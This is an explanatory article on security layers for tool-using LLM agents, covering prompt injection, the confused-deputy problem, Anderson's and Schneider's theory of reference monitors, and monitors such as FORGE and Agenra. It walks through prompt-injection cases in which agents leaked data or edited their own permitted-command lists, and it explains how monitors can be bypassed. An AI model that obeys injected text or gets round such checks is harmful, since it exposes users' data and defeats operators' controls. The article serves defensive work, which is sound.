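# Reference monitors, sandboxes and content filters: which security layer governs which risk for LLM agents

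## What can go wrong when a language model is given tools?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a database query or an email client, and acts on their results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and sort email. Most security problems with agents arise because they read text that strangers may have written while holding permissions that those strangers do not have.

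Three kinds of control guard agents. A reference monitor is a checkpoint outside the model that allows or blocks proposed actions. A sandbox is a confined environment that limits the files, network and credentials that running code can reach. A content filter inspects text and flags, redacts or blocks it. Each works on a different object, so adding a second control of one kind does not make up for leaving out another kind.

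### The agent loop

The model itself never executes anything. In the scheme that Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays out for developers, the model only emits a structured request, and other software carries it out. That other software is the harness: the ordinary code around the model that builds its input, executes its tool calls and returns the results. One pass through the loop goes like this:

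1. The harness assembles the input: the operator's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool name and arguments.
3. The harness executes the call. It queries the database, writes the file or sends the message.
4. The harness appends the result to the input and queries the model again.

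The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each result is added to the same text that holds the user's instructions and normally stays there for later passes. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so the operator's harness cannot intervene and the operator usually sees the calls only after they have run.

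One invented agent will serve as the example from here on. It answers customer-support requests for a company, and it has four tools:

- `read_ticket` returns the text of a support ticket, which a customer (or anyone else who can reach the support form) wrote.
- `query_customers` looks up records in the customer database, including names, addresses and account numbers.
- `run_python` executes Python code that the model writes, for instance to add up a list of refunds.
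- `send_email` sends a message. The model supplies the address, the subject and the body.

A control can sit at three places in the loop. It can inspect text entering or leaving the model, inspect a tool call before the harness executes it, or surround the running code so that a Python script can reach only what the operator has allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) bases its whole analysis on the tool call, because identity, permission and the origin of the request all have to be considered together there. It covers reads as well as writes, pointing out that an agent needs permission to open an inbox and that the inbox also supplies text from untrusted senders. A `read_ticket` call likewise needs permission and returns untrusted text.

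### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model may do so.

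A similar problem in web development is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the input to the database separately, so that the engine cannot interpret it as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes commands from data. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

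Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each piece of input in a role tag (system, user, tool output) and training the model to rank the roles. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal states reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal states. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Yet when a passage's style and tag disagreed, the classifiers' results followed the style, so text that sounded like a user's request was classified as one even under a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internal states, which outsiders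 don't have for closed commercial models, so it is less certain how far the figures apply to them.

Some researchers want to fix the model itself. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) examined nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for separating the two in any of them. Prompt wording and fine-tuning did not produce reliable separation without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changed the architecture so that data enters the model in a rotated numerical form, different from that of instructions. This raised separation scores but still falls short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

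People might not even want complete separation between instructions and data. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that agents depend on picking up instructions as they work. Tool documentation, for example, is outside text that has to change what the agent does. An agent summarising a bug report may find that the bug depends on another one and sensibly summarise both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. The instruction's wording alone may not be enough to tell the two apart.

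### The confused deputy

Security engineers called the resulting weakness the "confused deputy" problem long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

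Hardy could not blame any line of the compiler's code, which had been correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem arose because the compiler had both its own authority and its user's, and could not indicate which it was using. A confused deputy is a program like this, whose authority someone else uses for their own ends.

An agent fits the description closely. The example agent acts with the company's database access and email account, but the text that directs it may come from whoever wrote the ticket. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." According to *Silent Egress* (2026), in older cases such as Hardy's compiler the doubt was about which party the deputy was serving, whereas with an agent it is about what that party meant, because the agent cannot reliably tell a user's request to open a page from instructions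 in the page. An agent can also misuse its access without any planted text. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no right to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which does have access, runs the query.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but can only make a model's confusion less likely and less damaging. He advises assuming that an attacker who reaches the model has direct access to every tool it can call, and asking whether the system could tolerate that.

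The trusted computing base, a second old concept, explains why this advice is about the software around the model rather than the model itself. It is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold, and engineers try to keep it small enough to examine thoroughly. If the safety of the customer database depends on the model refusing bad instructions, the model is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why it is poorly suited to that role. Even if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. They compare the model to the no-execute bit, a hardware flag that stops a processor from running data as code, and ask what anyone could build on such a flag if it worked only most of the time. They consider provable defences that rely on such a component "perhaps impossible".

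### Seven risks

The word "policy" in the table means the rules that say which actions an agent may take, for whom and with which arguments.

| Risk | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hijacked instructions | The model follows instructions from material it read, against the wishes of its user or operator. |
| Unauthorised tool action | The agent makes a tool call that the policy forbids for this user, this task or these arguments. |
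| Data leaving through a permitted channel | Information reaches an outsider by a route that the rules allow, such as an approved command, a link or an email. |
| Harmful code execution | Code that the agent runs destroys files, steals credentials or attacks other systems. |
| Personal data disclosed in text | An answer, message or log identifies a person to somebody with no right to the information. |
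| Authorised action nobody wanted | A tool call satisfies every rule, and the user never intended it. |
| Misleading answer with no action | The agent gives its user a false or slanted answer and makes no improper tool call. |

Real incidents usually involve more than one of these risks. Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven attacks on commercial systems, and most of them begin with hijacked instructions and lead to another kind of harm. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a message with a hidden prompt led the assistant to search for private data and encode it in a harmless-looking link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but let the network command `ping` run without it. Text that an attacker had placed in a code file could therefore make the agent send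 out secrets inside the address lookup that `ping` performs. In both cases, data leaves through a permitted channel. In Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, injected text led to harmful code execution by making the agent edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run automatically. OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser, copied a user's personal details from a site where the user had logged in and pasted them into a text box on the attacker's page.

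Whether an unwanted action is unauthorised depends on what the policy says. Devin, another coding agent, had a tool for making a local web server public during testing. After a prompt injection, it used the tool to publish its whole file system. The tool accepted any port, so no rule prohibited the call, but a narrower rule would have made it unauthorised. Unwanted actions can also happen without an attacker. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes harm from an agent that carries out a benign request in a way the user did not intend.

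The last risk is the easiest to overlook because a log of the agent's actions would show nothing wrong. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model always choose that hotel. The agent has permission to read the listings, and all it does afterwards is answer the user.

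### How researchers measure defences

Comparing defences requires both the attack success rate and what Debenedetti and colleagues call utility. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks, so a buyer can learn very little about a defence from either number alone.

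AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, puts an agent into four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks with goals inside each setting gave 629 security cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an email or on a web page. Ordinary code checks the outcome, mainly from the state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. They measure utility with and without an attack.

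The 2024 scores describe outdated models, but they still help in interpreting such figures. More capable models were easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. Averages also hide large differences between attacks. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal that required two unrelated malicious steps never succeeded. Choosing the best of four phrasings for each case raised success by roughly another 10%, which is a reason to distrust any defence tested against only one fixed attack.

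Researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports results for 13 models from six providers in all four settings, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings. *StepGuard* (2026) adds results on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer workflows and some helpful third-party instructions. A defence that discards every instruction it finds in outside text would probably fail some tasks there.

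### Loose names

Buyers can't reliably tell from a product's label which control they are getting. The Frontier Model Forum uses "guardrails" both for fixed rules and for classifiers that are sometimes wrong. In *StepGuard* the guardrail is a model that judges a proposed action before it runs. "Firewall" traditionally means a set of rules for network traffic, but on an agent product it may mean a text classifier. David C warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Even a "sandbox" may cover less than a buyer expects. Bolin explains that the one in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from other servers have to enforce "their own guardrails".

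## What must a checkpoint satisfy to count as a reference monitor?

A reference monitor must meet three requirements. Every security-relevant action has to pass through it, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set these out for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson was concerned about a user with a legitimate account who writes a program to read somebody else's files. Locks and passwords don't stop such a person, so the defence has to control what running programs can reach. An agent that has read a malicious ticket is in much the same position, because it already has an account and permissions.

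Anderson pictures the permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, meaning a user or a program, and each column is an object, such as a file or a device. A cell lists what the subject may do to the object, for instance read it or write to it. Whenever a program tries to reach an object, the mechanism looks up the cell and allows or refuses the access. Anderson calls the idea a reference monitor and the hardware and software that carry it out a "reference validation mechanism", though people now usually call both a reference monitor. His requirements apply to the mechanism:

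1. It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can change the check can make it useless.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system.

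Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system was also far too big to serve as the mechanism itself, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Testers had broken into it in a number of exercises, which Anderson took as enough evidence that it could not protect itself. He thought similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the time.

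Anderson did not accept testing by attack as a substitute for a small mechanism. Groups of experts known as "tiger teams" had been trying to break into computer systems, and every known team had succeeded. He pointed out that a failed attempt would have left the state of the system unknown, because the result depends on how good the team is.

Eugene Spafford writes in his obituary *James P. Anderson* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2007) that people generally credit Anderson with inventing and explaining the reference monitor. Others also contributed to the idea. Anderson edited the report for a panel of ten, and his permission table comes from a 1972 paper by Scott Graham and Peter Denning. Denning later said that Anderson had acknowledged that paper as his source for the whole concept, and that Denning himself had got it from Jack Dennis.

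Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call the first requirement complete mediation. The system has to check every access to every object, including during startup, failure recovery and maintenance. They are wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because permissions may have changed since. An "always allow" button in a coding agent works this way. They also conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An agent's harness can do this only in part, because it records who opened the session but not which text prompted a given tool call.

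Saltzer and Schroeder also want the mechanism kept small because its code has to be inspected line by line. Mistakes that open an unwanted path don't show up in normal use, since ordinary users never try improper paths. They recommend listing what is permitted and refusing everything else. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. They offer all of these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be acceptable.

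### Four candidates

Suppose an operator wants to stop the example support agent from emailing customer records to strangers. They could put the rule in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), a text classifier, the tool dispatcher or the operating system kernel. The tool dispatcher is the part of the harness that receives the model's tool call and runs the matching function.

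| Candidate | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Text classifier | Only for the text that the harness passes to it | Yes, if the agent cannot change it | No |
| Check in the tool dispatcher | Yes for tool calls, no for what running code does | Yes, if the agent cannot write to its code or rules | Yes, if the rules are simple |
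| Operating-system kernel | Yes for files, processes and network connections | Yes, apart from bugs | No for a general-purpose kernel |

A rule in the system prompt is part of the model's input on every pass through the loop, but nothing makes the model apply it before acting. An attacker who can't edit the rule can still add text that changes its effect, which is as good as editing it. The mechanism that interprets the rule is the entire model, even if the rule is only one line long.

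A text classifier is a separate program, so the operator can keep it out of the agent's reach and run it on every input and output. However, it judges wording, and it checks tool calls only if the harness passes them to it too. However it is deployed, it can't meet the third requirement, verifiability, because its behaviour comes from numbers learned from examples and testers can only sample the texts it might receive. An attacker who finds wording that it misjudges can get past it without tampering with it. An action reviewer, a language model that judges proposed actions before they run, examines the actions themselves but is just as hard to verify.

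The check in the tool dispatcher comes closest to Anderson's definition. It can be a few dozen lines of ordinary code that compare an email address with a list, and the harness can run it before every call. The operator has to keep the code and the rules where the agent can't write to them. Otherwise an injection can make the agent change them, as happened when one caused the coding agent Amp to edit its own list of permitted commands. The agent must also have no way around the dispatcher. If scripts in `run_python` can open network connections, a script can send the records out without calling `send_email`. The dispatcher checks the call to `run_python` but not what the script does afterwards, so the check depends on something else confining the script.

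Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. The processor enforces this and keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory. But today's general-purpose kernels are much larger than GCOS III, which Anderson already considered too large. He proposed collecting the security functions in a small "security kernel" that people could verify separately. Even a verified kernel would be a poor place for this rule, because an email to a customer and an email to an attacker may both be encrypted traffic to the same mail server, and the kernel has no way to distinguish them.

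### What a perfect monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all three requirements cannot enforce every policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the policies that cannot be enforced by mechanisms that follow the steps of a running program and stop it when it is about to break the policy. Such a mechanism has information only about what the program has done so far, not about what it will do later or might have done instead.

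Schneider's definitions are quite broad. An execution is a finite or infinite sequence of steps, which for an agent can be its tool calls. A security policy is any test that accepts or rejects a whole set of executions, namely all those that a program is capable of. Write ok(σ) if a single execution σ is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. A program satisfies the policy exactly when ok(σ) is true for every execution σ of that program. Schneider calls a policy of this kind a property.
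2. If ok(τ) is false for a finite execution τ, then ok(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. If ok(σ) is false, then ok is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some finite number *i*.

The first condition is necessary because the monitor observes only one execution. The second is necessary because the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that later steps might repair. The third lets the monitor reject a bad execution after a finite time.

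Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing occurs within a finite prefix (the opening part of an execution) and no later step can undo it. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them. Ordinary access control is a safety property because the bad prefix ends with an attempt at a forbidden operation.

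Several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so an operator can write small rules separately and combine them. A monitor with a strict policy also enforces any looser policy that the strict one implies, but it may block executions that the looser policy would allow.

### An automaton for the support agent

Schneider expresses enforceable policies as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and transitions that give the next state for each step of the program. If the current state has no transition for the program's next step, the monitor halts the program before it takes that step. His simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after reading a file.

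A similar rule could bar the support agent from emailing an outside address after it has read a customer record. The automaton needs two states. It starts in `clean` and moves to `record_read` at the first database query.

| Current state | Next tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `clean` | `query_customers` | `record_read` |
| `clean` | any other call | `clean` |
| `record_read` | `send_email` to an outside address | none: halt |
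| `record_read` | any other call | `record_read` |

The monitor accepts the following trace:

1. `read_ticket`: the state stays `clean`.
2. `send_email` to the customer, confirming that the ticket has arrived: the state stays `clean`.
3. `query_customers`: the state becomes `record_read`.
4. `run_python`, to add up the customer's refunds: the state stays `record_read`.
5. `send_email` to the company's own billing team: the state stays `record_read`.

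It halts this one:

1. `read_ticket`, where the ticket contains an injected instruction: the state stays `clean`.
2. `query_customers`: the state becomes `record_read`.
3. `send_email` to the attacker's address: there is no transition, so the monitor halts the agent before the email leaves.

The monitor needs only the current state, the name of the tool and the address. It doesn't have to recognise the injection or work out why the model proposed the email. It also doesn't have to halt the whole agent when it blocks a call. Schneider shows that notifying the program and letting it try another step instead doesn't change which policies are enforceable, so a harness can return a refusal to the model as the result of the call and continue.

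This rule is too strict for a real support desk. Customers have outside addresses, so the agent could never look up an order and then email the customer about it. The operator could have the automaton track whose records the agent has read, and allow an outside email only if all those records belong to the recipient. That is still a safety property, although it needs more states and a reliable way to match addresses with customers.

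Deciding what counts as reading and sending is a more serious difficulty. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". Unless the automaton treats all of them as sending, it enforces a weaker rule than its author intended. The support agent could send data through a Python script with network access, or through a link that carries data when somebody clicks it. Reading has the same problem, because a ticket might contain a pasted copy of another customer's record. If the agent keeps notes between conversations but the harness starts a fresh automaton for each one, the agent may have customer data while the automaton is in `clean`.

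### Policies that compare executions

No monitor of Schneider's kind can exactly enforce the rule "The reply reveals nothing about another customer", even though it looks like the same sort of rule. Suppose customer B's account is either overdue or paid, and the agent answers a question from customer A with either "today" or "tomorrow".

One agent picks its answer at random, so it has four possible executions: overdue and "today", overdue and "tomorrow", paid and "today", paid and "tomorrow". Customer A learns nothing about B from the answer. A second agent always answers "tomorrow" if B is overdue and "today" if B has paid, so anyone who knows the pattern can work out B's status. Yet both of the second agent's executions are among the first agent's four. A monitor that judges executions one at a time and accepts all of the first agent's must therefore accept all of the second agent's too.

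The answer leaks information if the agent would have answered differently had B's record been different. The monitor can't check this because it would have to observe another execution. In Schneider's terms, an information-flow policy is not a property, so it can't be a safety property. Checking the reply for B's name would catch disclosures that name B but miss this one.

A monitor can only enforce a stricter substitute, such as "no reply to a customer after the agent has read anybody else's record". This rule prevents the leak in the example, but it also blocks replies from an agent that opened the wrong record by mistake and used nothing from it, or that compared two accounts to check for duplicates. The operator has to decide how much harmless work to give up. Some current monitors for agents try to reduce this loss by tracking which data went into each value.

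"Every ticket eventually gets an answer" is outside the class for a different reason. It is a property, since each execution can be judged alone, but no finite prefix violates it because the agent could still answer next, however long the customer has waited. Schneider's monitor can only prevent actions, so it cannot make the agent take a required one, such as answering a ticket.

### Monitors that edit, and actions they cannot prevent

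Schneider's monitor can only let a step through or stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors called edit automata, which can also suppress or insert actions. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of executions that already obey it.

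Suppose the support agent also had tools for issuing refunds and writing to an audit log, and the policy required a log entry after each refund. This policy isn't a safety property, because the next call can repair the violation caused by a refund without an entry. An edit automaton can hold the refund back while reporting success to the agent. It carries out both actions when the agent writes the log entry, and never issues the refund if the agent doesn't write one.

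Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for what they call infinite renewal properties, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and a program can decide whether a given finite execution is valid. In a renewal property, an infinite execution is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes. The refund rule qualifies because the books balance again after every log entry. All safety properties are renewal properties, so edit automata can enforce strictly more properties than monitors that only halt.

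Edit automata still can't enforce every policy, such as a rule that staff must eventually close every ticket they open. On a busy desk where new tickets always arrive before the old ones are closed, at least one ticket is always open, even if each is eventually closed. The infinite execution is valid, but it has no valid prefix except the empty one, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it has held back. Edit automata also don't help with the leak between customers, because they too work on one execution at a time.

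The bigger practical limitation for agents is that a monitor can't fake some actions. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Database queries are similar because the agent usually needs the real result before it can continue. Holding actions back therefore suits updates whose results the agent doesn't need straight away.

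*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) deals with a different limitation, which is that a monitor can prevent some actions but only observe others, such as the tick of a clock. One of the paper's policies forbids a login for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by refusing the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or the passing of time. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the system is still in compliance, but the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent that tick by stopping the system. This policy is a safety property that no monitor can enforce, so the converse of Schneider's theorem fails.

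Basin and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be enforceable. Any violation must come from an action that the monitor can prevent, a program must be able to decide whether a finite sequence of actions can still belong to a compliant execution, and the system must comply before it has done anything. For policies written as finite-state automata, like the two-state one above, a program can check enforceability in advance, although this can take a great deal of computation in the worst case. For policies written as pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack of memory, they prove that no program can check enforceability in every case.

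The same tool call can fall on either side of this division, depending on who runs it. The operator's harness can refuse a `send_email` call. A web search that runs on Anthropic's servers is more like a clock tick, because the operator's monitor can usually observe it only afterwards. The monitor can still refuse later actions because a search took place, such as sending outside email, but it can't block particular searches. An operator who needs to block them would have to withhold the tool or run the searches through their own harness.

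## How does a reference monitor judge a tool call?

A reference monitor compares each proposed tool call with a written policy before the harness runs it. The simplest monitors check only the tool's name and arguments. Others also use a record of what the agent has already read and done, or of where each argument came from. These monitors can stop attacks that a simple monitor would miss, but they need more information from the harness, and some block a lot of legitimate work.

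### One email from proposal to verdict

Suppose a customer called Ana asks when her refund will arrive. The support agent reads her ticket, looks up her record and proposes a `send_email` call with her address and a reply. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE, which would handle the call roughly like this:

1. FORGE intercepts the call. It wraps the function that the agent framework uses to run tools, so the call waits until there is a verdict. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, because a tool's own code might contact a server directly.
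2. It identifies the user for whom the agent is acting. The harness supplies a credential, such as a certificate or login token, and FORGE's policy engine verifies it. The agent can't gain permissions by claiming to work for an administrator.
3. It collects the facts that the rules refer to, including the arguments, the user's role and any earlier events that may have influenced the call.
4. It applies the rules for `send_email` to those facts. One rule might require the recipient's address to match the address in the customer's record.
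5. It returns a verdict. A rule that denies the call overrides any rule that allows it. If no rule applies, the operator's default decides, and Saltzer and Schroeder's advice would be to make that default a refusal.

When FORGE refuses a tool call, it sends the model an explanation. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of cooperating agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. The agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. When FORGE was on, it blocked 40 queries, and the agents asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct either way, but the average run was longer with FORGE, at 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.

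Some monitors have a third verdict, which is to ask a person. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool-call firewall that suspends the agent when a call looks risky. A reviewer sees the tool name, the arguments and the reasons for the warning, and has up to five minutes to answer. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) ties each approval to one exact call. If the agent edits an email after the reviewer has approved it, or tries to send it twice, it needs a new approval. Otherwise an injection could make the agent get a harmless draft approved and then change it.

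### Rules for single calls

The most direct policy lists the permitted tools and restricts their arguments. For the support agent, it could allow `send_email` only to addresses in the customer database. Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), controls privileges for each call in this way. Palumbo and colleagues classify its enforcement as deterministic, so adversarial text in a ticket cannot get around it, however persuasive it is. They also point out that Progent's policies can't depend on what influenced a call. The email rule would therefore let the agent send Ana another customer's record, because her address is in the database.

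The Open Agent Passport also enforces its policy before each tool call runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that attackers' success rate against it fell from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming that nobody had compromised the enforcement framework. That assumption is Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. The 0% is hard to interpret without a utility figure for the same policy.

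AEGIS provides weaker evidence. It extracts all the text in a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns for threats such as database attacks and sensitive file names, and then applies the operator's rules. It blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but Yuan and colleagues selected the attacks themselves from known techniques, and the patterns cover mostly the same categories. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all ordinary database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. Because AEGIS looks for text that resembles known threats, it has much in common with a content filter, even though it sits where a reference monitor would.

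### Rules about earlier events

FORGE can apply rules to the history of a call as well as the call itself. Operators write its policies in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. These three rules are part of a policy against data theft:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
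```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on another tainted event. The second rule applies to its own results, so taint spreads along a chain of events of any length. Two similar rules define `HasSecret`. The last rule denies an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and confidential data.

FORGE supplies the `DependsOn` facts from a graph of messages, tool calls and results, which links two items when one may have influenced the other. A tool call can't proceed until there is a decision, so Datalog suits the job because evaluation on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single answer. In a test with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

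Palumbo and colleagues tried the policy on an agent that summarises a document and emails the summary. When the document contained an injected instruction, an agent with only a warning in its prompt sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. Under FORGE, the agent never sent them, and it completed the harmless version of the task every time. However, the test covered only one attack on one small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

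The support desk couldn't use this policy. Ana's ticket is untrusted, her record is confidential and her address is outside the company, so FORGE would deny every reply that mentioned her account. The two-state automaton in the previous section was too strict for much the same reason.

Rules about history can also help an agent complete more tasks. τ²-Bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks with long written rules about bookings, refunds and payments. Palumbo and colleagues translated the rules for an airline and a shop into Datalog and ran three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The gains came mainly from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one call, which suggests that the refusals helped agents correct their mistakes. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly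 worse in both settings.

Agenra, the monitor by Shivakumar and colleagues, adds permissions that run out. In their main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The policy requires the email's body to come from a tool that removes the private fields, and the address to come from a particular directory lookup. It allows only one attempt, even if the mail server fails. Both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application must allow the call.

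The core of Agenra is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. One proof shows that when a policy requires an argument to come from a particular tool, every admitted call uses a value from that tool. This comes closer to meeting Anderson's third requirement, verifiability, than testing could. The guarantee still depends on unproved Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to the core and runs the tools.

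The trials with live agents were small and gave weaker evidence. Without a guard, attacks made an agent based on the model Qwen send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and one based on Hermes in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both numbers to zero, but so did a guard the researchers wrote by hand for this task. The attacks also disrupted the legitimate work. With or without a guard, Qwen delivered the right report in only 5 of the 20 runs and Hermes in 10. On tasks in GitHub, a site for sharing code, no attack on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 succeeded even without a guard, so those runs couldn't show any benefit from one.

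### Labels for trust and permitted readers

The support desk needs a policy that lets Ana's data go to Ana and to no other outsider. Information-flow control makes this possible by giving every value a label, which records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Three rules are enough:

1. A derived value is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.
2. The permitted readers of a derived value are the intersection of its inputs' readers, meaning the people who may read all of the inputs.
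3. The monitor allows `send_email` only if the recipient's address is trusted and the recipient is among the permitted readers of the body.

The intersection is necessary because a text that combines two records can reveal both. If a value has two inputs with trust *t₁* and *t₂* and reader sets *R₁* and *R₂*, its trust is *t₁ ∧ t₂*, which is true only if both are true, and its reader set is *R₁ ∩ R₂*. Shivakumar and colleagues use the same rule for trust in Agenra, but with levels such as Public and Confidential instead of reader sets. A combined value takes the highest level among its inputs.

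Here is how the rules label the support agent's data, with Ben as a second customer:

| Value | Made from | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ticket | Support form | No | Ana, staff |
| Ana's record, with her address | Customer database | Yes | Ana, staff |
| Ben's record | Customer database | Yes | Ben, staff |
| Refund total | Ana's record | Yes | Ana, staff |
| Reply about the refund | Ana's ticket, refund total | No | Ana, staff |
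| Comparison of the two accounts | Ana's record, Ben's record | Yes | Staff |

The monitor lets the agent send the reply to the address in Ana's record, because that address is trusted and Ana is a permitted reader. It blocks the same reply if the address appears only in the ticket. If an injected instruction asks for the account comparison, the monitor won't let the agent send it to Ana, because she has no right to Ben's data. The agent could send the comparison to the billing team if the operator had put the team's address in the policy.

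The rules allow the reply to Ana even though it is untrusted. They control who receives a text and don't check whether it is true, so an injection could still make the agent promise a refund that Ana isn't due. The operator could also require the body of the reply to be trusted, but then nothing a customer wrote in a ticket could influence the answer.

### Which inputs did a value depend on?

The monitor can easily apply the rules once it has the inputs used to produce each value. Identifying those inputs is harder because a model may use anything in its context when it writes a reply. FORGE's graph therefore links each message from the model to every earlier message the model received.

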